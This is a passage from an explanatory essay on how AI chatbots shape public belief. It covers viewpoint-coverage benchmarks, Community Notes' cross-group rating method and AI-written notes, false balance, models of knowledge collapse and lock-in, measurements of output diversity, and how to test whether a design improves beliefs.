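Mill was writing against silencing people, and a chatbot that gives one view silences nobody. Its omissions matter more, though, if most people rely on the same few systems. Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them, not only from their own teachers. A chatbot's one-sentence summary of each position falls well short of that. Links to articles by committed advocates would come closer, and so might a steerable model that argues the opposing case as strongly as it can with accurate claims.

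### Measuring the coverage of views

To test the first design, somebody has to list the reasonable views on a question and check how many of them an answer contains. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. Each person answered three of the questions in their own words, voted on other people's answers, and rated how well each model's reply represented their own perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). The researchers grouped people whose votes followed similar patterns and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it an average of at least 4. A model's score is then

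coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

averaged over the questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. Suppose a reply covers only the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants held, and a mixed position held by 5%. Its coverage is 2/6 = 0.33, but its weighted coverage is about 0.66.

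| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| A reply that covers one view (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| All eight models' replies pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |

A reply that covered a single view scored 0.17, which implies about six views on a typical question, so the average model covered two or three. On the weighted score, every model except DeepSeek V3 did worse than a reply that covered only the most popular view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, whose members don't all agree on whether a reply represents them. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

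A perfect score may also be impossible, because someone whose position gets one sentence out of six could reasonably say that the reply does not "mostly" represent her, even if that sentence is fair. The estimates for minority views are rough because about 60 people answered each question. If 5% of them hold a view, the estimate for that view is based on around three people's ratings.

Scoring a model on coverage alone rewards it for listing as many opinions as possible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in a reply that people actually support or consider defensible. If there are six such views, a reply that gives only three of them has coverage of 0.5 and validity of 1, while a reply that lists all six along with six invalid ones has coverage of 1 and validity of 0.5.

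Other researchers take their list of views from what people have already written. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from online discussions, groups them, and has a model judge which groups a reply expresses. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares AI-written book reviews with human ones. The models covered the human reviewers' topics much better than their perspectives. Asking a model to write as different people produced a wider range of topics than increasing the randomness of its word choices did. A chatbot could also write as different people to collect several viewpoints before it writes one combined answer, as long as the imagined people are not caricatures.

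Developers can also train models directly to cover a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives. An earlier method used separate models for different communities and another model to summarise their outputs.

### Testing for political even-handedness

To show that its model is politically neutral, as some governments now demand, a company can have people of different parties compare answers and judge which way they lean. Westwood and colleagues did this in 2025. Their scores cover seven of the models in the coverage study, all of which were judged to lean slightly towards the Democrats. On the 15 questions in both studies, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41).

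*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this as proof that covering many views is different from giving safe, centrist answers, but seven models are too few to prove it. If coverage and slant were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up by chance more than a third of the time. Still, an answer can clearly do well on one measure and badly on the other. A vague reply that the flight tax "raises important issues for everyone" may seem neutral to all readers while giving them none of the arguments.

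*Coordinates of Capability* describes a second test, by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, that maps which political views a model will express and which it refuses to express. A model can have a moderate average position because it defends a wide range of views when asked, or because it refuses to express any view outside the centre.

A third approach uses matched requests. An auditor asks for one essay in favour of the flight tax and another against it, then compares their length, quality of argument and number of caveats. If one essay is enthusiastic and the other opens with a warning, the model favours a side even though it fulfilled both requests. Nobody has to define the political centre for this test, but the auditor has to choose pairs that are comparable, unlike essays for and against vaccination, which should not be equally strong.

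These tests mostly concern requests for opinions or arguments. The Seattle summaries answered a question that looked factual, so a chatbot that offered several views only on openly political topics would not have offered them there. To find that kind of slant, a tester has to compare what readers think after reading different accounts, as Shu and colleagues did.

### Text that opposed groups both approve

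Another approach is to let people with different politics choose the text. Community Notes, the best-known example, adds short corrections with sources to posts on X. Volunteers write the notes and rate how helpful each other's are. X shows a note to everyone if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which they named after the programme's original title. As *Understanding Birdwatch* sets it out, the software predicts each person's rating of each note as

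predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous this rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful people find this note beyond what the other terms explain. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean in opposite ways. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It isn't given data on who is on the left or right, but in practice the leanings line up closely with politics. X shows the note if iₙ is above a set threshold.

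Suppose 80 left-leaning people and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes as 1 (helpful) or 0 (unhelpful). Let the baseline be 0.5 and every rater be equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and give the left a leaning of −1 and the right +1.

| | Left says helpful | Right says helpful | All raters | Note's leaning, fₙ | Note's own term, iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 80% | 70% | 78% | −0.05 | 0.25 |

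For note A, the formula gives 0.5 + 0 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1 on the left and 0.5 + 0 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0 on the right. Leaning explains all of its support, so nothing is left for its own term. For note B, it gives 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.8 on the left and 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.7 on the right. A simple majority vote would rank note A first because most of the raters are on the left, but X's method would rank note B first. (The real system also pulls iₙ towards zero, which mainly holds back notes with few ratings.)

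A developer could train a chatbot on a score that rewards approval from raters on both sides of a political divide, instead of average approval. Answers that flatter one side's opinions would then score low, because raters on the other side would mark them down. This training would not stop personal flattery unrelated to politics.

### AI-written notes and group statements

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes, while people still rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had supported this division of labour, arguing that trust in a note should come from the people who approve it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

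Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes using ratings from 42,521 people. The table shows average ratings estimated from their statistical model, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 75 | 85 | +9.5 |
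| Centre | 79 | 88 | +9.8 |
| Right-leaning | 73 | 74 | +1.2 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings from people across the political spectrum. Ratings were better on average, but nearly all of the gain came from raters on the left and in the centre. Raters could also see which notes were AI-written, so their opinions of AI may have affected the scores.

X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI system could not write about a post until enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18), but the two kinds did not differ significantly in how many would have qualified to be shown.

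Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed Community Notes and 52% of those shown in June 2026. No human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts on which X showed one. AI writers have helped increase the number of notes shown daily by 86%.

The company trained this writer on notes that raters had found helpful. Other models discard drafts unlikely to win approval and delete published notes that get poor early ratings. X also lets AI systems with a higher success rate submit more notes. Like chatbot post-training, these steps favour output that pleases raters, but a note has to please raters on both sides. Miller and colleagues, who work for the platform, measure approval, speed and views but not accuracy. If raters miss a certain kind of mistake, this process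 does not discourage it.

AI can also draft a statement for a group to agree on. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups in Britain write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted which draft each member would prefer. The group then criticised the chosen draft, and the language model revised it. The study involved 5,734 people, and participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Their views also tended to move closer together, and the successful statements included some of the minority's points.

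Approval is a sensible goal for a statement meant to record what a group can accept. But people may also agree because a fluent draft is easy to accept, and agreeing on flight taxes doesn't make a group more likely to be right about how much flights pollute.

### False balance

One objection to giving several views is that some questions have a right answer. If a chatbot gives equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism and the claim that they don't, it makes a rejected idea look respectable. Mill partly allowed for this when he wrote that in mathematics there is nothing to be said for the wrong side, and that weighing two sets of reasons belongs to subjects on which people can reasonably differ.

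Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can create false balance if designers define the range of reasonable views badly. Their definition of "reasonable" makes this mistake easy, because an answer can qualify if large parts of the population agree with it, whatever the evidence. A false belief held by a third of the public could therefore be included unless designers add a rule to exclude it.

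They suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, but note that language models struggle to do this. The chatbot would also have to say whose support it means. If 61% of the public want stricter gun laws, that figure measures the policy's popularity, but a similar majority believing that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs would be weak evidence that one did. For that question, the views of specialists and the strength of the evidence are more informative.

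Many political questions contain both kinds of disagreement, and a chatbot can answer them in parts. On the flight tax, it should give the best estimate of how much aviation contributes to warming, with a range that reflects the uncertainty, and should not invent an opposing camp. It can then set out the different opinions on who should bear the cost. Questions that fall between the two kinds are harder, such as how many people would stop flying if fares rose by a tenth. Economists' estimates may differ for good reasons, and the chatbot should report their range instead of treating each estimate as a political position.

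### Who decides which views are reasonable

Every list of acceptable views depends on the people who made it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that a coverage score reflects who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and how the judges settled their disagreements. It suggests that testers could keep a separate list for each group. This could show, for example, that a reply covers most American opinion but little Indian opinion. A chatbot would still have to choose a list when it answers.

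Taking the list of views from a survey avoids relying on a company's judgement, but it ties the answer to current opinion. A view held by 1% of people has only a 45% chance of appearing at all among 60 participants. A survey in a slave-owning society might have missed abolition, the kind of dissent that Mill wanted to protect. Experts could add neglected views, but that brings back the problem of choosing the experts. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) also point out in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that including every group does not guarantee that users see the full range of valid ideas.

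Cross-group approval handles part of this problem better. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that such approval reduces the risk of governments or companies bending the rules to suit themselves, because a platform's users decide together. The platform still sets the approval threshold and decides who may rate.

Whichever method a company uses, it could publish the list of views and explain each exclusion so that critics can challenge specific omissions.

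### Whether agreement tracks truth

The evidence on the notes X has displayed is encouraging. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. They also cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The accuracy study dates from 2024, before AI systems wrote any of the notes, so we can't use it to judge how accurate the notes are now.

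The accuracy of the notes X shows doesn't account for the accurate notes it leaves out. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that X shows only about 10% of all notes, and that accurate notes on politically sensitive subjects often fail to appear because the two sides don't agree. Some notes also disappear after X has shown them. *Community Notes* (2025) likewise warns that the method favours topics where people can reach consensus and may neglect checkable but politically divisive claims.

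This is unavoidable because the formula has no term for whether a note is true. In the earlier example, the note's own term would be only 0.1 for an accurate note that 95% of the left and 25% of the right found helpful, but 0.3 for a mistaken note that 80% of each side found helpful. Cross-group approval therefore works best when the two sides make different mistakes and each can spot the other's, and it doesn't protect against errors they share.

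Raters can also abuse the system. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who tried to suppress helpful notes. In the worst cases, nearly all helpful notes stayed hidden and most notes shown were unhelpful. It is hard to tell how close the real system is to these cases, because nobody knows the raters' intentions.

Community Notes can leave a post alone when its raters disagree, but a chatbot has to reply to the person who asked. If it used only statements that both sides approved, it would have little to say about the most divisive questions, including those with good evidence on one side. Developers could instead choose facts based on the evidence and use cross-group ratings to choose between accurate ways of presenting them. For the Seattle strike, that would mean keeping every important fact about the workers and the city, and picking the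 version that supporters and opponents of strikes both considered fair.

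## Keeping knowledge and belief varied across a population

A chatbot can describe the Seattle strike fairly to each reader and still give millions of readers the same account. If that account leaves something out, they all miss it. There is good evidence that AI answers are less varied than the web pages people might otherwise have read, but very little on whether this is making people's beliefs more alike.

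### Why shared errors are worse than separate ones

Suppose there are two towns of 1,000 people in which everyone gets 10% of factual questions wrong. In the first, people learn from different books and neighbours, so about 100 people are wrong on any given question and the other 900 could correct them. In the second, everyone asks the same chatbot and believes it. Everyone is right on nine questions out of ten and wrong on the tenth, when nobody in town can correct the mistake. The towns are equally accurate on average, but only people in the first town can find their mistakes by talking to each other.

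Most real populations fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe how far errors go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone makes the same one. Suppose N people each estimate a number, their errors have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Independent people would have an average with variance σ²/N, so this group is worth only

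N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. At ρ = 0.2, 1,000 people count as 1,000/200.8, or about five. Adding more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 1,000 people count as | 1,000,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

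A chatbot can make each person's estimate more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. If 1,000 people make independent estimates that are typically off by 10%, their average is typically off by about 0.3%. If they all copy a chatbot that is typically off by 4%, each person does better, but their average is typically off by 4% too.

This loss of independence matters only where people's judgements are pooled, as they are in different ways in elections, markets and scientific debates. People's errors were already correlated before chatbots, since pupils used the same textbooks. The harm depends on how much chatbots raise the correlation, which nobody has measured.

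### How an answer returns as training data

Shared errors can also last longer than separate ones. Some users believe a chatbot's answer, and a few repeat it in essays, articles and posts that developers then use to train later models. Rare views can disappear in this process. If 5% of texts about the dinosaurs' extinction attribute it to volcanoes, a random batch of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no such text, and a model trained only on that batch could not learn the idea from it. Models also tend to produce likely words, which makes rare views even rarer.

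Training one model on another's output is an established technique called distillation. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites findings that a model can improve by learning from its own output, but that repeating the process gradually narrows what it does.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a person can write an article whose substance comes from an AI. In its example, a journalist asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films of all time and then writes the piece herself. Developers who try to filter AI-written text out of their training data would miss this article, because a detector of AI writing would pass it. Journalists who rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. Retrieval also speeds up this feedback loop, because a chatbot can fetch today's article tomorrow without retraining.

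### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Knowledge collapse is the narrowing of what people can readily learn as more of it passes through similar AI systems. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) presents a simple model of when this would happen.

In the model, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. People can pay full price to draw a sample from the whole distribution or a lower price for an AI sample that leaves out the tails. They choose whichever leaves them better off, and what they learn joins the public stock of knowledge. The model estimates public knowledge from the 100 most recent samples and measures how far that estimate is from the truth.

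In Peterson's model, public knowledge converges to the true distribution when there is no discount on AI, but ends up 2.3 times further from the truth with a 20% discount. This can happen without anyone in the model believing anything false. The Decoder gives Peterson's example of someone who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy", which leaves out the other causes even though it is not a hallucination.

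The figure of 2.3 describes the model and is not a forecast, and two assumptions push it upwards. In the model, the AI always leaves out the tails, although a real chatbot can make an obscure fact easier to find for someone who would never have gone to a library. Public knowledge also consists only of the latest 100 samples, so anything people stop looking up disappears, whereas real societies have archives. Peterson does allow that people may seek out neglected knowledge if they think it is worth having, which would lower the figure, though they would first have to know that they were missing something.

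Economists have described another route to collapse. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a community in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what the community knows. When AI advice replaces some of that work, the community's knowledge grows more slowly. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model with this mechanism and accepts that the risk is real. But it argues that the outcome depends on how much less effort people make when AI helps them, which the model's builders did not measure. It also objects to the model's assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge, and it rejects the proposed remedy of making AI deliberately imprecise, arguing that competition and politics would prevent this in most cases.

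People may be able to escape such traps by noticing when copied knowledge fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* summarises work by Collins and colleagues in which simulated people could learn from an AI that tracked the population's average belief. The work builds on Rogers' paradox, the result that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep checking the world. The paradox held with the AI too, but it disappeared when people who had copied something that didn't work could then learn for themselves.

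### The lock-in model

Knowledge can also narrow because people mistake their own opinions for new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a noisy observation of it. The AI learns the users' beliefs, combines them and reports the result, and the users revise their estimates.

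The AI's report already contains the users' own earlier beliefs, but they assume it is an independent source, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and reports it back to them.

Whether recycled opinion outweighs new evidence depends on how much the AI and the users trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of recycled opinion by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is greater than 1, recycled opinion grows exponentially while each user's new observations add only a fixed amount per round, so chance results from the first few rounds eventually outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users then never converge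 on the truth, but always do if the factor is 1 or less.

With 100 users, weights of 0.1 each give 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is on the threshold, and weights of 0.2 give 4. Even slight trust could therefore be enough for lock-in in a large population if the weights stayed the same as the population grew, but the AI probably gives each user less weight when there are more of them. If it gives all its users together the weight of one person taken at face value, then (N − 1)λ₁ = 1, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means users would have to treat the AI as more certain than it claims to be.

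The theorem also doesn't establish how large the error will be. It shows that the group's estimate will not settle exactly on the truth, but a large group's early observations may already average out close to it. People might lock in 66.1 million years ago as the date of the dinosaurs' extinction when the true figure was 66.0 million. The more certain harm is that they become so confident that later evidence cannot change their minds.

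Another simulation ran the loop in words. GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and the authority they consulted, which could see all their opinions. On all four topics, the simulated people converged on a view near one end of the scale. But they received no new outside evidence, and the same small model played every part, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

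### Counting distinct claims

To find out whether AI output is narrow, researchers need to measure its epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims about the world in a body of answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 27 models and 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall.

1. They put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to each model, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. This produced 1.7 million answers.
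2. A language model split the answers into 70 million separate claims.
3. Another program grouped claims that meant the same thing. It put two claims together if each logically implied the other.
4. The researchers calculated the share p of claims in each group and combined the shares into one score.

The score, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species, is

exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim has a share of 85% and three others have 5% each, the sum is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150 ≈ 0.59, and the score is exp(0.59) ≈ 1.8. The score is lower because a reader will usually see the same claim, even though there are still four.

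Comparing equal numbers of claims would understate how varied the more varied models are, because a limited sample misses more of their rare claims. The researchers therefore estimated how complete each sample was from the number of claims that appeared only once, much as Turing estimated the chance of seeing something new. They then trimmed the larger samples until all the samples were equally complete.

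Variety rose between late 2022 and 2025 in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 made the largest gains. But every model scored lower on variety than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most varied, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search results. The real gap is probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the models' samples.

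| | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| Models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Web search | 3,111 |
| Small models, from memory | 1,130 |
| Medium models, from memory | 910 |
| Large models, from memory | 724 |

Wright and colleagues suggest that large models are less varied because they memorise more and so repeat the same material. Another possible reason is that small models make more mistakes. The score counts every distinct claim, true or false, so a model that made up a new birthday for Adam Kalai each time would score as more varied than one that always gave the correct date. The researchers accept that diversity has to be read alongside accuracy but did not measure accuracy, so the result is not a reason to prefer small models.

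The comparison with search has a similar limit, because web pages contain errors too. Few people read 40 pages on one topic, so the gap measures what a population could find more than what one person would learn.

### Persistent sameness

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reached the gloomier conclusion that language models often give similar replies to open-ended requests. They gave 25 models 100 such requests, repeating each one 50 times, and scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models gave the same nine words.

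Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. The earlier team had compared its scores with those for replies to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

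The team also counted ideas directly and found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models compared it to a river. People might make the comparison just as often, since it goes back to ancient Greece. The team tried to find out by collecting human answers online, but gave up because they suspected most of the submissions came from AI.

The findings of Wright's and Jiang's teams are compatible. Wright's team varied the wording of each request and counted claims about the world, while Jiang's team repeated identical requests, many of them for creative writing. A model may be able to make more distinct claims than its predecessor and still give nearly everyone who asks the same question the same reply. Kirsten and colleagues found this in recent models. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often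 Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they gave Euclid's proof every time, though mathematicians know at least 200 others.

### Whose knowledge is missing

Narrow answers leave out some people's knowledge more than others'. Wright and colleagues checked which of the models' claims also appeared in Wikipedia, both in English and in the main local language of eight countries. For topics from five of the countries, the models reflected the English pages significantly more than the local ones. They didn't reflect the local pages significantly more for any country. The models also covered American topics better than topics from any other country.

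Suppose English pages about the Berlin Wall focused mostly on American presidents' speeches, while German pages focused more on the families it divided. A pupil who asked in English would read mostly about the presidents, even though nothing in the answer would be false. The study used only English requests, so a pupil who asked in German might get a different account. Page length could also explain part of the gap, because a short local page contains fewer claims to match.

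The problem can start before a model is involved. The researchers had to leave Saudi Arabia out of the comparison because the local-language pages on its topics had so little content. However well developers train an AI system, it cannot report local knowledge that nobody has written down.

### From uniform output to uniform belief

None of this shows that people now believe the same things. The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Qiu and colleagues, who measured the variety of ideas in what 167,062 people typed to ChatGPT models on a public website over about a year, focusing on morality, politics and religion.

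Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. If models learn users' ideas and repeat them back, variety should also start falling faster whenever a retrained model replaces an old one. On the main measure, this happened after all three updates in the data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

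The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The data also record what people asked about, not what they believed. Someone who types more questions about abortion and fewer about religion may not have changed her mind about either. A new version may be better at some tasks, which would change what people use it for. The researchers cite laboratory experiments in which opinions became less varied after people used AI, but consider the settings too artificial to represent everyday use.

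People's beliefs may stay more varied than AI output because people don't accept everything they read, they have other sources, and most of the persuasive effect of a conversation fades within months. Sycophancy also helps keep beliefs varied, because a chatbot that echoes its users gives different answers to people who disagree. A developer who removes sycophancy may therefore make people's beliefs more alike. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, this would be an improvement because people would come to share the true belief.

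### When shared belief is good

Disagreement about whether the Earth is flat has little value. When a claim is true and well supported, a population is better off if nearly everyone believes it. People who have to act together, for instance during an epidemic, also need some facts in common. Kirsten and colleagues likewise say that a standard answer is often useful and that models should not always aim for the greatest variety.

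Shared answers may even help new ideas to form. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that if AI explains inflation or photosynthesis to millions of people in the same terms, they have a common starting point and can more easily connect ideas from different fields. He predicts, but has not tested, that variety will fall at first and that new combinations of ideas will follow, but only if people build on the standard answer instead of simply accepting it.

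A shared error looks just like a shared truth to the people who hold it. A population can guard against this without spreading false beliefs. For example, its members can agree that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs while some know the evidence from the crater, others know the dates of the eruptions in India, and a few specialists keep working on the volcanic hypothesis. The population mainly needs to maintain a variety of evidence, methods and people able to check claims, plus a variety of opinions on questions that are still open.

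### Getting more variety from AI systems

Retrieval has the best measured effect. In the study by Wright and colleagues, it raised models' scores by about 70%, but it helped more with topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with those from other countries. The gain was larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across countries). The researchers searched from the United States, which probably favoured some countries' sources. A developer could search from the country concerned, in its own languages, and translate the results.

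The benefit also depends on people continuing to write the documents. *RAG Collapse* found that a model's answers become less varied when it retrieves documents it wrote earlier. Wright's team therefore recommends limiting the amount of AI-written text in the databases that chatbots search, although this would not exclude articles that people base on AI answers.

Developers can also change how a model picks its words. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which is meant to make text more varied, but 61% of pairs of replies still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers should address the problem in training too. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one had shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They got better results by rewording the request, for example by telling the model to work out what most models would write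 and then do something else. Among the replies they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not test the quality of the metaphors.

Developers could have a model vary its answer only when several answers are valid. Telling it to avoid the obvious answer is a bad idea for factual questions, because the obvious answer is usually right. If one pupil gets Euclid's proof and another gets a different valid proof, both learn something correct, and their class knows two proofs. A pupil who wants more can ask for alternatives, though Kirsten and colleagues found that even strong prompting recovered only part of the missing variety.

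### Keeping several independent sources

If one chatbot misleads everyone in the same way, an obvious remedy is to have several. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that when a few models distribute most knowledge, their owners gain power over which subjects the public considers important and what it learns about them. In a simulation in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024), AI propaganda typically persuaded half of the simulated humans, and up to 85% when they relied on only a few channels.

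More providers help only if they make different mistakes. Five companies whose errors correlated at 0.6 would be worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent sources. Nobody has established the real correlation. Jiang's team found that different companies' models produce similar wording and ideas, and suggests shared training data as one possible cause. This finding doesn't concern errors, but it is a warning sign. But the eight models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested covered far more viewpoints together than the average model did alone, though some of that gain would come from reading eight replies of any kind. To be independent, a provider would probably need different data and different raters.

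All providers also depend on people who find things out, and AI is reducing some of those people's income. Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, cites an estimate that a website at the top of Google's results may lose 79% of its traffic from a search when an AI summary appears. In a 2025 Pew Research Center study of 900 volunteers, people who saw such a summary clicked an ordinary search result only 8% of the time and a link inside the summary 1% of the time. If news organisations can't earn money from readers, AI systems will eventually have no reporting to draw on when answering questions about current events.

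AI companies could pay for the material they use. Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* up to $25 million a year, and some lawyers propose a compulsory licence that would require AI providers to pay the news industry a fee. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* also recommends investing in the institutions that collect and check human knowledge.

How the money is divided would matter as much as the amount. Payment for each use would mostly support sources that chatbots already cite, so it could keep a large newspaper in business while doing little for a local one. It would do nothing for the missing Saudi pages, because nobody can license a page that doesn't exist. To fill such gaps, someone would have to pay people to write about subjects that AI systems cover badly, in the languages of the people who know those subjects best.

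## How to test whether a design protects belief

Paying people to write missing pages, adding warning labels, and improving training protect belief only if users end up with better-founded beliefs. Researchers have to test people as well as AI systems to find out whether this happens. Several recent trials include most of what such a test needs, but few followed people for more than a few weeks.

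### Counting false beliefs as well as errors

The psychological argument that chatbots distort belief more than people do included a proposal for independent audits. Auditors would measure a system's errors and biases, how knowledgeable users think it is, and how much they trust its answers. The auditors could then estimate, before the system's public release, how much its errors would affect people's beliefs.

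The expected number of false beliefs is

claims × error rate × uptake of false claims

Suppose auditors compare two systems on 1,000 claims each, and users believe true and false claims equally readily.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 4% |
| Uptake | 60% | 80% |
| False beliefs | 30 | 32 |
| True beliefs | 570 | 768 |

System B makes fewer errors but leaves users with two more false beliefs, because they believe more of what it tells them. If auditors counted only false beliefs, they would rank the more accurate system as more harmful. But System B also leaves users with 198 more true beliefs, so it is worse overall only if one false belief outweighs 99 true ones. That might be so for drug doses, but hardly for film trivia, so auditors should report the numbers of both true and false beliefs for each subject.

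The proposal uses trust to predict uptake, but the trials of warning labels showed that trust is an unreliable guide. People who distrust AI can still change their minds a good deal after talking to it. In one experiment in *Just the facts*, an AI's debunking lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 8.7 points, relative to a control group, among people with low trust in generative AI (one standard deviation below average). The drop was 11.9 points among people with high trust, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant in that experiment alone.

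Trust can also grow when it shouldn't. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic or unfair chatbot replies. Participants often failed to find the problems they expected, and overall they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any. Auditors should therefore ask people what they believe about specific claims and measure trust separately.

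### Telling true claims from false ones

Suppose a warning lowers the share of false claims that people accept from 50% to 30%. In a test containing only false claims, the warning would look like a success. But if it also lowers acceptance of true claims from 80% to 60%, people have become more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points.

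*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends judging interventions by how well people tell true content from false. Interventions commonly reduce belief in true content too. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and Zhang tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false information, but also made factual information seem less credible.

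A design can reduce true beliefs without changing the gap between people's acceptance of true and false claims. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's claims are true, and a warning lowers acceptance of both true and false claims by 20 percentage points. Per 1,000 claims, the warning prevents 10 false beliefs and 190 true ones. Researchers should therefore report acceptance of true and false claims separately, along with the gap.

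### The parts of a sound trial

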